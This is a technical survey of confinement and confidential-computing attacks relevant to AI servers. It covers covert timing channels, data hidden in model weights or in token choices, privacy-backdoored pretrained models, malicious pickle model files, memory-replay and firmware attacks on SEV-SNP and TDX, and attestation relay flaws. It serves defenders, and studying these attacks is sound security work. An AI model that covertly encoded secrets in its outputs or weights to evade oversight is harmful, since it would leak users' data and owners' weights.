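Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong answers and claim compensation for them, but will usually not notice a leak.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can retain the data until its owner next runs it, write it to a file, or send a message. It can also encode data in the bill, since the program's owner has to get a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to between a few bits and tens of bits.

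A hostile program can also leak data without sending it directly. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The hostile program can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, while a second program run by the attacker keeps trying to write to the file and records when it fails. This looks harmless because the hostile program only reads the file. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which another program on the machine can detect from changes in its own speed.

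Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for this last kind of leak, through effects such as system load that nobody intended for communication. Researchers now use it more broadly, including for hidden storage such as the file lock.

A program that keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program cannot leak in these ways, but Lampson considered this restriction impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to an operating system that the customer trusts, and required the customer to confine every other program that the hostile program calls. For the bill and the covert channels, the customer decides in advance what an observer will see. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program down or add dummy disk reads until the load matches a fixed pattern.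 Lampson warned that this could be expensive, and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage should set a limit on it instead.

AI services often break the no-memory rule to run faster. A prompt cache shared between customers keeps data from one request to the next, and it leaks information even when the software isn't malicious.

### Putting a number on the leak

*Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, by Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, shows how to calculate the maximum amount of data a program can leak in one run. If an observer can distinguish N possible outcomes of the run, it leaks at most log₂ N bits, however cleverly the programmer encodes them.

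A program that can end at any of T distinguishable times leaks at most log₂ T bits per run through its ending time. With 1,024 possible times, the limit is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A hostile program could reach this limit by reading ten secret bits as a number from 0 to 1,023 and waiting that many clock ticks before ending.

Doubling the number of possible ending times raises the limit by only one bit. Fletcher and colleagues considered a 1 GHz processor that runs a program for up to 2⁶² cycles, or about 150 years. An observer who knows the exact cycle on which the program ends learns at most 62 bits from it. If the processor always rounds the running time up to a multiple of 2³⁰ cycles, about one second, the limit falls to 32 bits.

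| What the observer can see | Distinguishable outcomes | Most that one run can leak |
|---|---|---|
| The program always ends at the same time | 1 | 0 bits |
| It ends at one of 1,024 times | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| It ends at any cycle within 150 years | 2⁶² | 62 bits |
| The same, rounded up to about a second | 2³² | 32 bits |
| At each of 1,000 moments, it uses memory or doesn't | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

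The bound holds for any program, so the customer doesn't have to read the code. But it covers only one run and only what the observer can see in the calculation. If the program can also vary when it uses memory, it can leak one bit at every opportunity, so the total leak grows in proportion to the running time.

A chatbot that streams its reply has the same weakness. Suppose a hostile server can send each token after one of four distinguishable delays. Each delay then carries two bits, so a 500-token reply can carry 1,000 bits, enough for three 256-bit keys. A reply sent all at once, at a time rounded up to the next second, could leak only a few bits through its timing.

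### A processor for programs that nobody trusts

van Dijk, Devadas and Fletcher (2012), in *A secure processor architecture for encrypted computation on untrusted programs*, proposed Ascend, a processor meant to keep a user's data private even if the program is hostile. Ren, Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Implementation of the Ascend Secure Processor*, built it and explained how it works.

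The user encrypts the data and decides in advance how long the program will run and how many bytes will come back. Ascend decrypts the data inside the chip and runs the program. The program can reach outside memory only through oblivious RAM (ORAM), which hides the addresses, and only at fixed intervals. It has to wait if it needs memory sooner, and if it needs nothing when an access is due, the chip makes a dummy access that looks like a real one. If the program finishes early, the chip continues with dummy work until the time is up. The chip then encrypts a result of the agreed size, or the program's unfinished state if it needed longer.

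An operator who watches the chip's pins therefore sees the same behaviour for any two inputs. Only the chip's encryption circuits can use the key that protects the data, so the program cannot leak that key.

Most of the slowdown comes from ORAM. In simulations by Fletcher and colleagues, fetching 64 bytes required moving 24.2 KB, and standard test programs took 3.35 times as long as on an unprotected processor. Accessing memory at fixed intervals slows programs further because they differ in how often they need memory. One program used memory 80 times more often on one input than on another, so no single interval suited both.

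Fletcher and colleagues therefore allowed a small leak. Their processor chose one of four access rates at the start of each of 16 periods, which gives 4¹⁶ possible patterns and leaks at most 16 × 2 = 32 bits. This slowed programs by 20% on top of the ORAM overhead, so they took about four times as long as unprotected programs. At the same power, a fixed rate that leaked nothing was a further 30% slower. The time at which a program ends can leak up to 62 more bits, for a total of 94, unless the processor also hides it.

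Ren and colleagues also estimated a roughly fourfold slowdown for the finished chip, using simulated delays close to those of the real design. The prototype had 25 processor cores, and its ORAM controller took up about half the area of one core. The chip lacked the small circuit that spaces memory accesses evenly, so the estimate probably excludes time spent waiting for the next slot.

A large language model would probably slow down much more than fourfold, because the test programs found much of their data in the processor's cache, while a language model keeps reading weights that don't fit there. Ascend also doesn't let other devices read or write its memory directly, which a GPU needs to do, and it can serve only one customer at a time. It doesn't protect against power or electromagnetic measurements. Its most useful lesson for AI servers is that hardware can enforce a fixed schedule without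 anyone having to trust the program. An ordinary neural network already follows a fixed schedule, so enforcing one could add much less overhead than it does for general software.

### Training data hidden in the weights

Ascend encrypts the result for the user. If the user then shares the result, a hostile program can leak secrets by hiding them in it. This is a particular problem when the program trains a model, because the result contains thousands to billions of numbers that nobody can check by eye.

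*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies a customer who trains a model on private data with somebody else's code. The code runs in a sealed environment that has no network connection and erases everything but the finished model. The attacker, who supplied the code, sees nothing until the customer has checked that the model is accurate and either published it or let people send it queries.

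If the customer publishes the model's weights, the simplest method is to hide data in their last digits. Changing a weight from 0.73150 to 0.73142, for example, stores the number 42 and barely affects the model. If the attacker uses b bits of each weight, a model with ℓ weights can hold ℓ × b bits of hidden data. One of the image classifiers in the study had about 460,000 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits and the attacker uses 16 of those bits, the model can hold about 7.4 million bits, enough for about 900 of the 50,000 training pictures if they are stored as small grey images without compression.

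A customer can destroy data hidden this way by rounding the weights. The attacker can avoid that by using each weight's sign, with a positive weight for 1 and a negative weight for 0. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, and the hostile code adds a penalty to that measure:

P = (λ/ℓ) · Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ)

Here θᵢ is a weight, sᵢ is the secret bit written as +1 or −1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of −0.3 that should be positive adds 0.3 to the sum, while a weight of 0.3 adds nothing. Training gradually pushes most weights towards the right sign. Song and colleagues also used a penalty that makes the weights rise and fall with the secret data, such as the brightness of pixels. Both penalties resemble those that programmers routinely add to prevent overfitting, so a customer who reads the code could easily miss them.

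In one experiment, encoding data directly in a text classifier's weights made it leak 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

The hostile code can also leak the secret even if the attacker never sees the weights. It adds made-up pictures to the training data and stores the secret in their labels. Each picture stores one bit if there are two possible labels, and three bits if there are ten. The model memorizes these pictures while learning its real task. The attacker can then generate the same pictures, submit them as ordinary queries, and read the secret from the answers. Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete faces from a model that only classified people as male or female. A grey picture of 50 × 50 pixels, with eight bits per pixel, would take 20,000 queries at one bit each, so limiting queries helps.

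The 2017 experiments used small models. In a model with 7 billion weights, one hidden bit per weight would amount to 875 MB, enough for the text of more than a thousand books. The experiments don't show how well such a large model would work with data hidden in its weights. But companies often run language models with only four or eight bits per weight, which suggests that a 16-bit model could give up several bits per weight to hidden data and still work well.

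### Pretrained models that record what they learn next

The attack by Song and colleagues required the customer to run hostile training code, but later researchers found that hostile weights can be enough. Many companies download a public model and fine-tune it on their own data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed that someone who alters the public model beforehand can recover individual examples from that data, even if the company uses its own untampered training code. Their attack works on several kinds of model, including transformers, the type used for language models.

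It exploits the way training changes a weight. When a neuron adds up its inputs times its weights, one training step changes the weights by

new w = w − ηg · x

where x is the list of inputs, η is the step size, and g measures how strongly the neuron's sum affects the error. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1, receives the inputs 2 and 3, and ηg is 0.1. The new weights are 0.3 and −1.3. They have changed by −0.2 and −0.3, which is the input multiplied by −0.1. The attacker knows the original weights, so they can subtract them and recover the input up to a scale factor.

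In normal training, thousands of examples change the same weights, and their effects mix. An attacker who designs the model can avoid this by planting neurons that respond to very few inputs and stop responding after the first one, so that each keeps a copy of one example. In this simple version, the attacker also has to see the fine-tuned weights.

Feng and Tramèr found that altered models also weaken the practical case for differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, usually by adding noise. The limit is set by a number called ε. In the basic form of differential privacy, an attack that tests whether a record was in the training data can correctly flag members at most e^ε times as often as it wrongly flags non-members. That factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 but about 3,000 for ε = 8, which gives very little protection. Developers often accept such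 loose settings because known attacks on unaltered models do much worse than the limit allows. Feng and Tramèr could get close to the limit on an altered model, so the mathematical guarantee still holds, but developers lose the extra safety they were counting on.

A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), shows how an attacker can alter a pretrained model to tell more accurately whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. The method works on image models and on the common types of language model. The paper recommends that developers publish checksums, short fingerprints that let users detect changed copies. Checksums protect against a stranger who uploads an altered version of a well-known model, but not against a backdoor planted by the original developer.

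### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can also compromise the machine. Python, the language of most AI software, has a standard format for saving objects, called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include calls to other functions. Opening a model saved this way can therefore run any program the file's author chooses, before anyone uses the model.

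In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Each file began with code that gave a remote attacker control of the computer that opened it. The files were deliberately broken after this code, so it ran before loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them, partly because it couldn't handle broken files. Hugging Face removed the models after the report and improved the scanner.

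A hostile file of this kind has the same access as the program that loads it. On an inference server, that can include prompts, other models and the keys to encrypted weights. Hostile code added to a software library update can get the same access. Confidential computing gives little protection here, because the code runs inside the protected area with the customer's permissions.

Newer formats such as safetensors contain only the numbers and a description of their layout, so opening a file doesn't run any code. They are worth using everywhere, but they don't prevent the attack by Feng and Tramèr, which needs only the numbers.

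### Firmware that misroutes memory traffic

Malicious system software can steal secrets from a program that is not itself malicious. AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine from such software, but in 2026 researchers published several software attacks that break this protection.

Large processors now consist of several smaller chips, connected by an internal network that carries each read or write to the right place. AMD calls its network Infinity Fabric. When the machine starts, firmware from the motherboard maker writes some of the routing rules, in particular those for devices such as network cards. A cloud operator can replace this firmware, so SEV-SNP treats it as untrusted.

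Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that hostile firmware could divert data on its way to memory by changing the routing rules for devices. The hardware locks the routing rules for memory, so the firmware couldn't change those, but the device rules took priority when the two conflicted, contrary to AMD's documentation.

The most important writes to divert are those from AMD's security processor, which sets up SEV-SNP and fills in the table that assigns each page of memory to a virtual machine. If those writes go elsewhere, the table never gets its proper contents, and the hardware that relies on it no longer keeps the hypervisor out. The security processor receives no error and finishes as usual.

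The attacker can then read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine. Schlüter and colleagues also forged attestation reports and switched on debug mode for a victim's machine without SEV-SNP detecting it. The attack needs control of the firmware and the hypervisor, so an ordinary co-tenant cannot use it. It needs no physical access, and Tom's Hardware reports that it works every time. That makes it more practical than TEE.fail for a dishonest operator, or for an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems remotely.

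Encrypting the traffic to the GPU would not protect the prompts from an attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory, because that attacker can read the prompts before the driver encrypts them.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD confirmed it. They also wanted to test Intel's processors but gave up because the software that checks the routing there is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published attack on Intel is therefore weak evidence that its design is safer.

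*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the same research group, describes a related attack called BreakFAST. It diverts the security processor's writes to other components on the chip instead of to devices, and those components accept the writes because they come from a privileged source. The attacker can then switch off the hardware that stops devices from reading a protected machine's memory. According to the overview, the routing depends on dozens of components in ways that nobody can test exhaustively, so fixing these two flaws may not end the problem.

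Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, attacked SEV-SNP through a different part of the processor. They changed a protected program's stack pointer, which marks where the program keeps its temporary data. They found that this undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees if the machine has simultaneous multithreading turned on, which lets each core run two threads at once.

### Corrupting GPU memory with an ordinary program

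Sometimes an attacker needs no special privileges. DRAM stores bits in rows, and reading one row over and over can flip bits in the rows beside it, an effect known as Rowhammer. This can let a program change data that it has no permission to write. If the change affects a table that controls access to memory, the program may gain access to other people's data.

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack on four NVIDIA workstation cards. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the GPU. The researchers used the attack on an RTX A6000 to gain full control of the host computer.

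GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte when error correction was off. An attack by the same team a year earlier had caused 16. Graphics memory has a defence that refreshes the neighbours of rows that programs read very often. GPUThor reads the row beside its target much more often than the decoy rows that keep this defence busy, while earlier attacks read them all about equally.

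After the earlier attack, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which stopped that attack. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but it can mistake three wrong bits for one and flip a correct bit. With error correction on, attacking one part of an RTX A6000's memory with GPUThor for a day caused 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it.

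An operator who watches the error counters should therefore notice the attack long before it causes many silent changes. Even failed attempts can put the card out of action every couple of hours, which is serious for a shared service. The researchers also advise operators not to share a GPU between customers and to restrict untrusted GPU programs. Giving each customer a whole GPU blocks attacks by other customers, but not by hostile code that a customer has unknowingly installed.

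All four cards use GDDR6 memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM instead, so these experiments don't show whether the attack would work on them.

### Trojans in the chip

Someone can also build a Trojan into the hardware. Bloom, Leontie and colleagues explain in *Hardware and Security* that chip companies buy parts of their designs from suppliers and often have other companies manufacture the chips, which may let an outsider add a hostile circuit. Ordinary tests check that a chip does what it should, so they can miss a circuit that stays inactive until a rare trigger. Testers can compare a chip's power draw or timing, which attackers also measure to find keys, with that of a trusted sample. But chips of the same design differ slightly, so this comparison can miss a small Trojan. Testers can also try to trigger rarely used circuits, and a system can use chips from different manufacturers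 to check each other. A customer who rents an AI server can do none of this and has to trust the chip maker.

### Knowing which software is running

Digital signatures and reproducible builds help customers avoid Trojan software. A signature shows that a file came from a particular developer and that nobody has changed it since. It offers no protection if the developer is dishonest or someone has stolen the signing key.

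Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler adds details such as dates and folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anybody can compile the published code and check that they get exactly the program that the developer distributes. This prevents a developer from publishing harmless code and secretly shipping a malicious program. Somebody still has to read the code and spot the problem, though, and the penalties that Song and colleagues added to training would be easy to overlook.

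Reproducible builds don't work as well for models. Repeating a large model's training would be extremely expensive, and small differences in the order of parallel arithmetic can change the result. Even if the weights were reproduced exactly, nobody could read them the way a programmer reads source code. A company that fine-tunes a public model on sensitive data therefore has to rely mainly on the developer's reputation, a checksum, and keeping the fine-tuned weights private.

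### Limiting what software can send out

A customer who can't be sure a program is trustworthy can still limit what the program sends. The basic steps, which follow Lampson's rules, are to give the program network access only through a gateway, to erase its memory between customers, and to fix the size and timing of its outputs as far as possible.

Output limits protect weights much better than they protect keys, because weights are much larger. Suppose a hostile inference server hides one bit in each token by choosing between two equally suitable words. At 10,000 tokens per second across all its users, the server would need about 25 years to leak a terabyte of weights but less than 0.03 seconds to leak a 256-bit key. The program that generates text should therefore never have access to the key that protects the stored weights. A separate component can decrypt the weights and then erase its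 copy of the key, much as Ascend keeps its key away from the program.

Limits on output size are less useful when the customer wants a large output. A training program, for example, has to return a whole model, which is large enough to hide a lot of data.

Hardware can also track secret data inside a program. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) labels sensitive data in an experimental processor, along with any result the program calculates from it. The hardware lets labelled data leave the protected area only if the program has followed an approved sequence of steps. Otherwise, it sends zeros instead. The design slowed programs by 5.69% on average and made the hardware 10.8% larger.

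KingsGuard is designed mainly for programs written in good faith that have bugs an outsider might exploit. It doesn't stop timing leaks, so a malicious program could still leak data by varying when it finishes. Whoever builds the program also supplies the approved paths, so a malicious author could approve one that leaks. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, would have to check those paths.

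### Why attestation doesn't show that code is honest

Attestation only matches fingerprints, so if the customer has approved a Trojan program, a genuine report will confirm that it is running. As Asad and colleagues explain, AMD's security processor measures a virtual machine's initial contents. That measurement doesn't include model files or libraries that the machine downloads later, so the approved program has to check each file's fingerprint before opening it. If the approved program has a bug, an attacker can take control of it by sending a malicious input after it starts, and the original report will remain valid.

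Fabricked undermines attestation more directly, because the attacker can forge the report. Customers can reduce this risk by rejecting machines whose firmware lacks the relevant fixes, if the version in the report is reliable. AMD has started to include more information about the platform in the report. According to Asad and colleagues, current firmware checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, which earlier attackers used to get around SEV-SNP, and the report records that this check has taken place.

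Attestation is most useful to a model owner when independent reviewers have read the inference program's source code and somebody has reproduced the build before the owner approves the resulting fingerprint. The owner has to repeat the review for each new version, which takes time when software changes every week. A smaller program is much easier to review, so it helps to leave out general-purpose tools and any code the service doesn't need.

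## Replay of old data, repeated runs and relayed evidence

Genuine data can be out of date or come from the wrong machine. An attacker who controls memory or a disk can replace the current ciphertext with an old one, which also decrypts correctly. An attacker who can make a program run again on the same secret gets another chance to measure it. Someone on the network may be able to present one machine's attestation report as another's. Version numbers can expose old data, but stopping repeated measurement requires a limit on how often a program uses a secret, and stopping report substitution requires tying the report to the user's connection.

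### Why old data passes the checks

Suppose a program records how many queries a customer has left. It writes 100 and later overwrites this with 20. Someone who saved the encrypted 100 then puts it back at the same address. Because the address and key are the same as before, the hardware decrypts it correctly and the customer has 100 queries again.

A message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that requires a secret key to compute, does not prevent the replay of old data. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) points out that an attacker can replace current data with older data that was once valid. If the attacker also restores the old MAC, the data and MAC still match.

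The hardware can detect the substitution if it keeps a version counter for each piece of memory and includes the counter in the MAC. Say the 100 was version 4 and the 20 is version 5. The old data comes with a MAC for version 4, but the processor computes one for version 5, so the check fails. But a large memory needs too many counters to fit on the processor chip, so most of them have to be stored in ordinary memory, where the attacker can restore old counters too.

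A hash tree, or Merkle tree, protects the counters with further counters. *SecScale* (2024) describes the tree used in Intel's older consumer processors. Each node holds the counters for the nodes below it, and its MAC depends on a counter in the node above. An attacker who restores version 4 must also restore an old copy of the node that records version 5, then an old copy of the node above that, and so on up to the root, which the attacker cannot replace because it is on the chip.

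A server with 64 GiB of protected memory has 2³⁰ lines of 64 bytes. With eight branches per node, the lowest level of the tree has 2²⁷ nodes, the next has 2²⁴, and the tenth has one. To check one line, the processor may have to check ten nodes. If a node takes 64 bytes, the processor reads an extra 640 bytes to check 64 bytes of data, and the whole tree fills about 9 GiB. The processor can stop early when it reaches a node it has already checked and cached, but when a program jumps around a large memory, the cache will often hold none of the lower nodes needed. Writing is also slower, because each write changes counters further up the tree.

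Intel and AMD left freshness out of their server designs to avoid this overhead. A neural network alone would need much less protection. Its weights don't change during inference, so one version number can cover all of them, and the accelerator can calculate most other version numbers, as Seculator does. But an AI server also has a CPU whose memory holds keys and access tables, which change unpredictably.

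A technical paper by Intel (2026) describes two modes of memory protection for TDX. Logical integrity, the default, marks each line with a bit that shows whether protected software wrote it. Cryptographic integrity adds a MAC of just under 30 bits to each line. The hardware stores the MAC in space otherwise used for error correction, which avoids extra memory traffic but makes the memory less reliable. The MAC covers the ciphertext, the address and the key, but no version counter. Intel therefore promises protection in both modes against replay by software, but not by a physical attacker.

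### BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop

In the BadRAM attack, which European researchers published in December 2024, the attacker changes the size that a memory module reports. The machine then has two addresses for the same memory cells, and AMD's SEV-SNP guards only one of them. A hostile hypervisor can use the other to save a protected virtual machine's ciphertext and restore it later. The researchers used this to forge attestation. AMD's firmware now checks for such duplicate addresses at startup, and Intel's firmware makes a similar check before it enables protection.

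Battering RAM (2025) gets past a start-up check because its interposer behaves normally until the check is over. It then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to a statement by the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The interposer cost under $50. According to Keysight (2025), it let the researchers read and write the plaintext of programs in SGX and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. SGX is more exposed because it encrypts all the programs it protects with a single key, whereas SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key. On SGX, an attacker can run their own program, give it an address that the victim used, and have the hardware decrypt the victim's old ciphertext.

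Battering RAM works only on DDR4 memory, because DDR5 sends its commands in a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to replay data, which works on DDR5 and uses an interposer that makes selected writes disappear. If memory holds an encrypted 100 and the program writes 20, the 100 stays there, and the processor receives no error. The attacker doesn't need to read, copy or move anything at that moment, as long as the right old data is already there.

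The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. Unlike the passive interposer in TEE.fail, this one works at the memory's full speed, so the server's owner would not notice a slowdown. Someone can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and firmware, which a cloud operator has. De Meulemeester and colleagues also consider someone adding an interposer to a server before delivery, and governments compelling a company to give them access.

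### From a dropped write to a forged launch record

Page tables translate the addresses a virtual machine's programs use into physical locations in memory. Intel TDX encrypts each virtual machine's page tables with that machine's own key and lets only Intel's trusted firmware change them. Otherwise a hostile hypervisor could point one virtual machine at another's memory.

When the hypervisor provides memory for a new page table, the firmware first fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the memory keeps its old contents, which the attacker has arranged to be ciphertext that decrypts into page-table entries of their choice. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

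The attacker's virtual machine can't decrypt a victim's memory because it has a different key, but it can corrupt the victim's control record, which includes a flag for debug mode. Anything the attacker writes there decrypts into random-looking bits under the victim's key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the flag on. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Once the flag is on, the hypervisor can request the victim's memory in plaintext from the firmware. The attacker then restores the original record, and the victim keeps running with an unchanged attestation status.

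Forging a launch record is simpler because the attacker does it to their own virtual machine. TDX records a fingerprint of the software that a virtual machine starts with and encrypts it with that machine's key. The attacker's virtual machine uses the same key, so the attacker can replace the fingerprint of their backdoored software with that of a trusted program. When the attacker requests an attestation report, the firmware issues a valid one with the false fingerprint.

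| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a victim's debug mode and read its memory | Works | The MAC detects writes with the wrong key |
| Replace the launch record of the attacker's own virtual machine | Works | Works |

For an AI service, cryptographic integrity therefore protects users' prompts from the debug-mode attack but may not protect the weights. An attacker could use a forged launch record to trick the model owner into releasing the key to the weights, much as they could use a report signed with a stolen attestation key.

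DDRop also works against SGX and SEV-SNP, but the forged report was shown only on TDX. The researchers consider it the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). An attacker may not need an interposer on AMD processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that, like Fabricked, misroutes the security processor's memory traffic and lets the hypervisor read protected memory or forge reports.

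Neither company has promised to stop physical replay. The security company Fortanix told Intel about a possible attack using an interposer that can replay old data. Intel replied that the attack was outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it did not plan to list it as a vulnerability. A complete fix needs counters in the hardware. Until a server processor has them, a customer who doesn't trust the operator needs other assurance that nobody has tampered with the memory modules.

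### Leaks that add up over many runs

Counters and hash trees do nothing about an attacker who lets the machine process current data correctly, again and again. The limit of log₂ N bits from the last section is for one run with N distinguishable outcomes. Over k runs there are Nᵏ possible sequences of outcomes, and

log₂ Nᵏ = k · log₂ N

So if one run can leak 10 bits, 1,000 runs on the same secret may leak up to 10,000.

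The real total is often much smaller, because a program that behaves identically every time leaks the same 10 bits in all 1,000 runs. The total grows only if something changes between runs, such as the input or the time of day. A hostile program can use such a change to select which 10 bits to send next. With an honest program, the attacker may choose inputs that make it leak different parts of the secret.

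Fletcher and colleagues, who calculated the limits for Ascend-style processors, proposed run-once keys to prevent replay. The user encrypts the data with a key for one session, and the processor erases its copy of the key when the session ends. An operator who has kept the encrypted data can submit it again, but the processor can no longer decrypt it. The key has to be stored in the processor because an operator could restore an old copy of a disk with the key still on it.

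A customer who can accept a small leak could allow a key to be used for more than one run. If each run can leak at most 10 bits and the customer accepts 32 in total, the key can be used for three runs. An attacker who learned 30 bits of a 256-bit key would still have 2²²⁶ possible keys to try.

### MicroScope

A processor can repeat part of a program even if the program runs only once. MicroScope, an attack that Skarlatos and colleagues published in 2019, uses this repetition to get a clear measurement from a very noisy side channel. It targets SGX, which protects a program's data but lets the operating system manage the program's memory pages.

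Modern processors work ahead. While one instruction waits for data, the processor carries out later ones, and it discards their results if the first instruction fails. As *Selectively Delaying Instructions to Prevent Microarchitectural Replay Attacks* (2021) explains, MicroScope turns this into a loop:

1. The operating system marks a page as missing. The victim will read this page just before it does something that depends on the secret.
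2. The processor begins the read. While it looks for the page, it works ahead on the secret-dependent step, which the attacker measures.
3. The processor finds that the page is missing, discards the work it did ahead of time, and hands control to the operating system.
4. The operating system leaves the page missing and resumes the program, so the processor starts the read again.

The attacker averages the measurements across passes, as in an ordinary timing attack, until the signal is clear. They then restore the page, and the program continues normally.

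Run-once keys don't prevent this, because all the repetitions happen within one run, while the key is still valid. MicroScope could also weaken masking, which relies on noise to hide each random share. If the program picks its random numbers before the repeated step, every repetition handles the same shares, and the attacker can average out the noise.

The processor works only a few hundred instructions ahead, so the attacker can repeat a small step but not a whole neural network layer. The attack also requires control of the operating system, and the demonstrations were on SGX. A hypervisor can block pages of a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine too, so a similar attack there seems possible. *Selectively Delaying Instructions to Prevent Microarchitectural Replay Attacks* proposes a processor that tracks the instructions it has discarded and delays them the next time until they are safe to execute.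 This would require new hardware. Software can protect itself by avoiding secret-dependent steps, so that repeated measurements reveal nothing about the secret.

### Why inference gives an attacker so many runs

Every query from every customer uses the same model weights, so a company can't encrypt them for a single run and then let the key expire, as it can with a medical record used in a single analysis. It is still worth erasing the key that protects the stored weights once they are loaded, but the weights stay in memory and are used in millions of runs.

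The hostile server in the last section, which hid one bit in each token, would need about 25 years to leak a terabyte of weights. But a large service runs copies of one model on many servers, and if 100 of them each leaked a different part of the weights, they would leak the whole terabyte in about three months. The owner therefore has to add up the possible leakage over all copies of the model, because a limit per server is not enough.

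Physical measurements accumulate in the same way. Horvath and colleagues used up to 20 million traces to recover the weights of two layers on a small GPU. A camera that ran its model 30 times a second would produce that many in about eight days, but the attacker would also need to know or control its inputs.

Prompts are less exposed, but a server may process one more than once. Chat software normally sends the model the whole conversation with each new message. Without a prompt cache, the model processes the first message of a 20-message conversation 20 times. A hostile operator could also discard the reply so that the user's software sends the question again. TLS rejects an exact copy of an earlier network message, but it accepts a retry, which carries the same text in a new message. Chat software can reduce this risk by limiting automatic retries.

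### A genuine report from another machine

Attestation already has a defence against simple replay. The client picks a random number called a nonce, and the server has to include it in its report. An old report contains the wrong nonce, so the client rejects it. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, treats replay separately from relay attacks, in which the report is new but comes from a different machine.

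Suppose a client wants to reach a protected server but has connected to an attacker's computer. The client sends a nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the real server and returns the server's report. The report is recent, the signature is valid, and the fingerprint belongs to the approved software. If nothing ties the report to the client's connection, the client accepts it and encrypts its prompt for the attacker.

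Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. The attacker reads each prompt, forwards it to the real server, and returns the real answer, so the service seems to work normally. Chuang and colleagues did something similar in TEE.fail, using evidence from another computer's GPU to get their unprotected applications through NVIDIA's attestation.

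To match the report to the connection, many designers put something from the connection into the report during the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up encryption. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examined seven of these methods using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Each method put at least one of these into the report: a nonce from the client, the server's public key, or a value that both sides derive early in the handshake. None of the methods prevented relay attacks.

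SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names two real services affected by the finding, Contrast, made by the company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. According to slides by Sardar (2026), Meta's design had passed an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits, but the review did not use formal methods. Meta later changed its specification to include both a nonce and the server's public key, but this combination was another of the seven methods that failed.

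The severity of the flaw depends on what the report contains. If it contains only a nonce, an attacker who can redirect the connection needs little else. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. The analysis by Sardar and colleagues includes attackers who have obtained that key. But Sakurai considers designs that put the server's certificate in the report to be robust, and only those that rely on a nonce to be weak. The two positions are compatible if the private key never leaks. However, customers use attestation partly to limit the damage when something else fails, so it is reasonable to want a design that stays secure even if the connection key is stolen.

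The vulnerability received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for BadRAM and 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues take this as a sign that attested connections are among the weakest parts of confidential computing. But such scores are lower when an attack requires physical access or high privileges. A cloud operator has both, so the scores are a poor guide for customers who worry mainly about the operator.

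### Tying the report to the connection

As a remedy, Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. By then the client and server share a secret that nobody else has, and both can derive a short value from it. The protected server puts this value in its report, and the client compares it with its own. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the server, with different secrets. If the value is 51 on the first and 83 on the second, the server's report contains 83 and the client rejects it. The attacker can't get a report containing 51 as long as the protected program accepts only values from its own connections.

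Several vendors have changed their software. In September 2026, Privasys abandoned the vulnerable method in two of its libraries and moved to attestation after the handshake. The September version of the paper by Sardar and colleagues lists Contrast as still vulnerable, but according to a vulnerability notice that OffSeq (2026) published on 27 September, the problem affects only versions before 1.16.0. Cocos AI, another affected project, acknowledges in its response, *TLS and TEEs*, that none of the implementations achieved even the weakest level of binding in the analysis.

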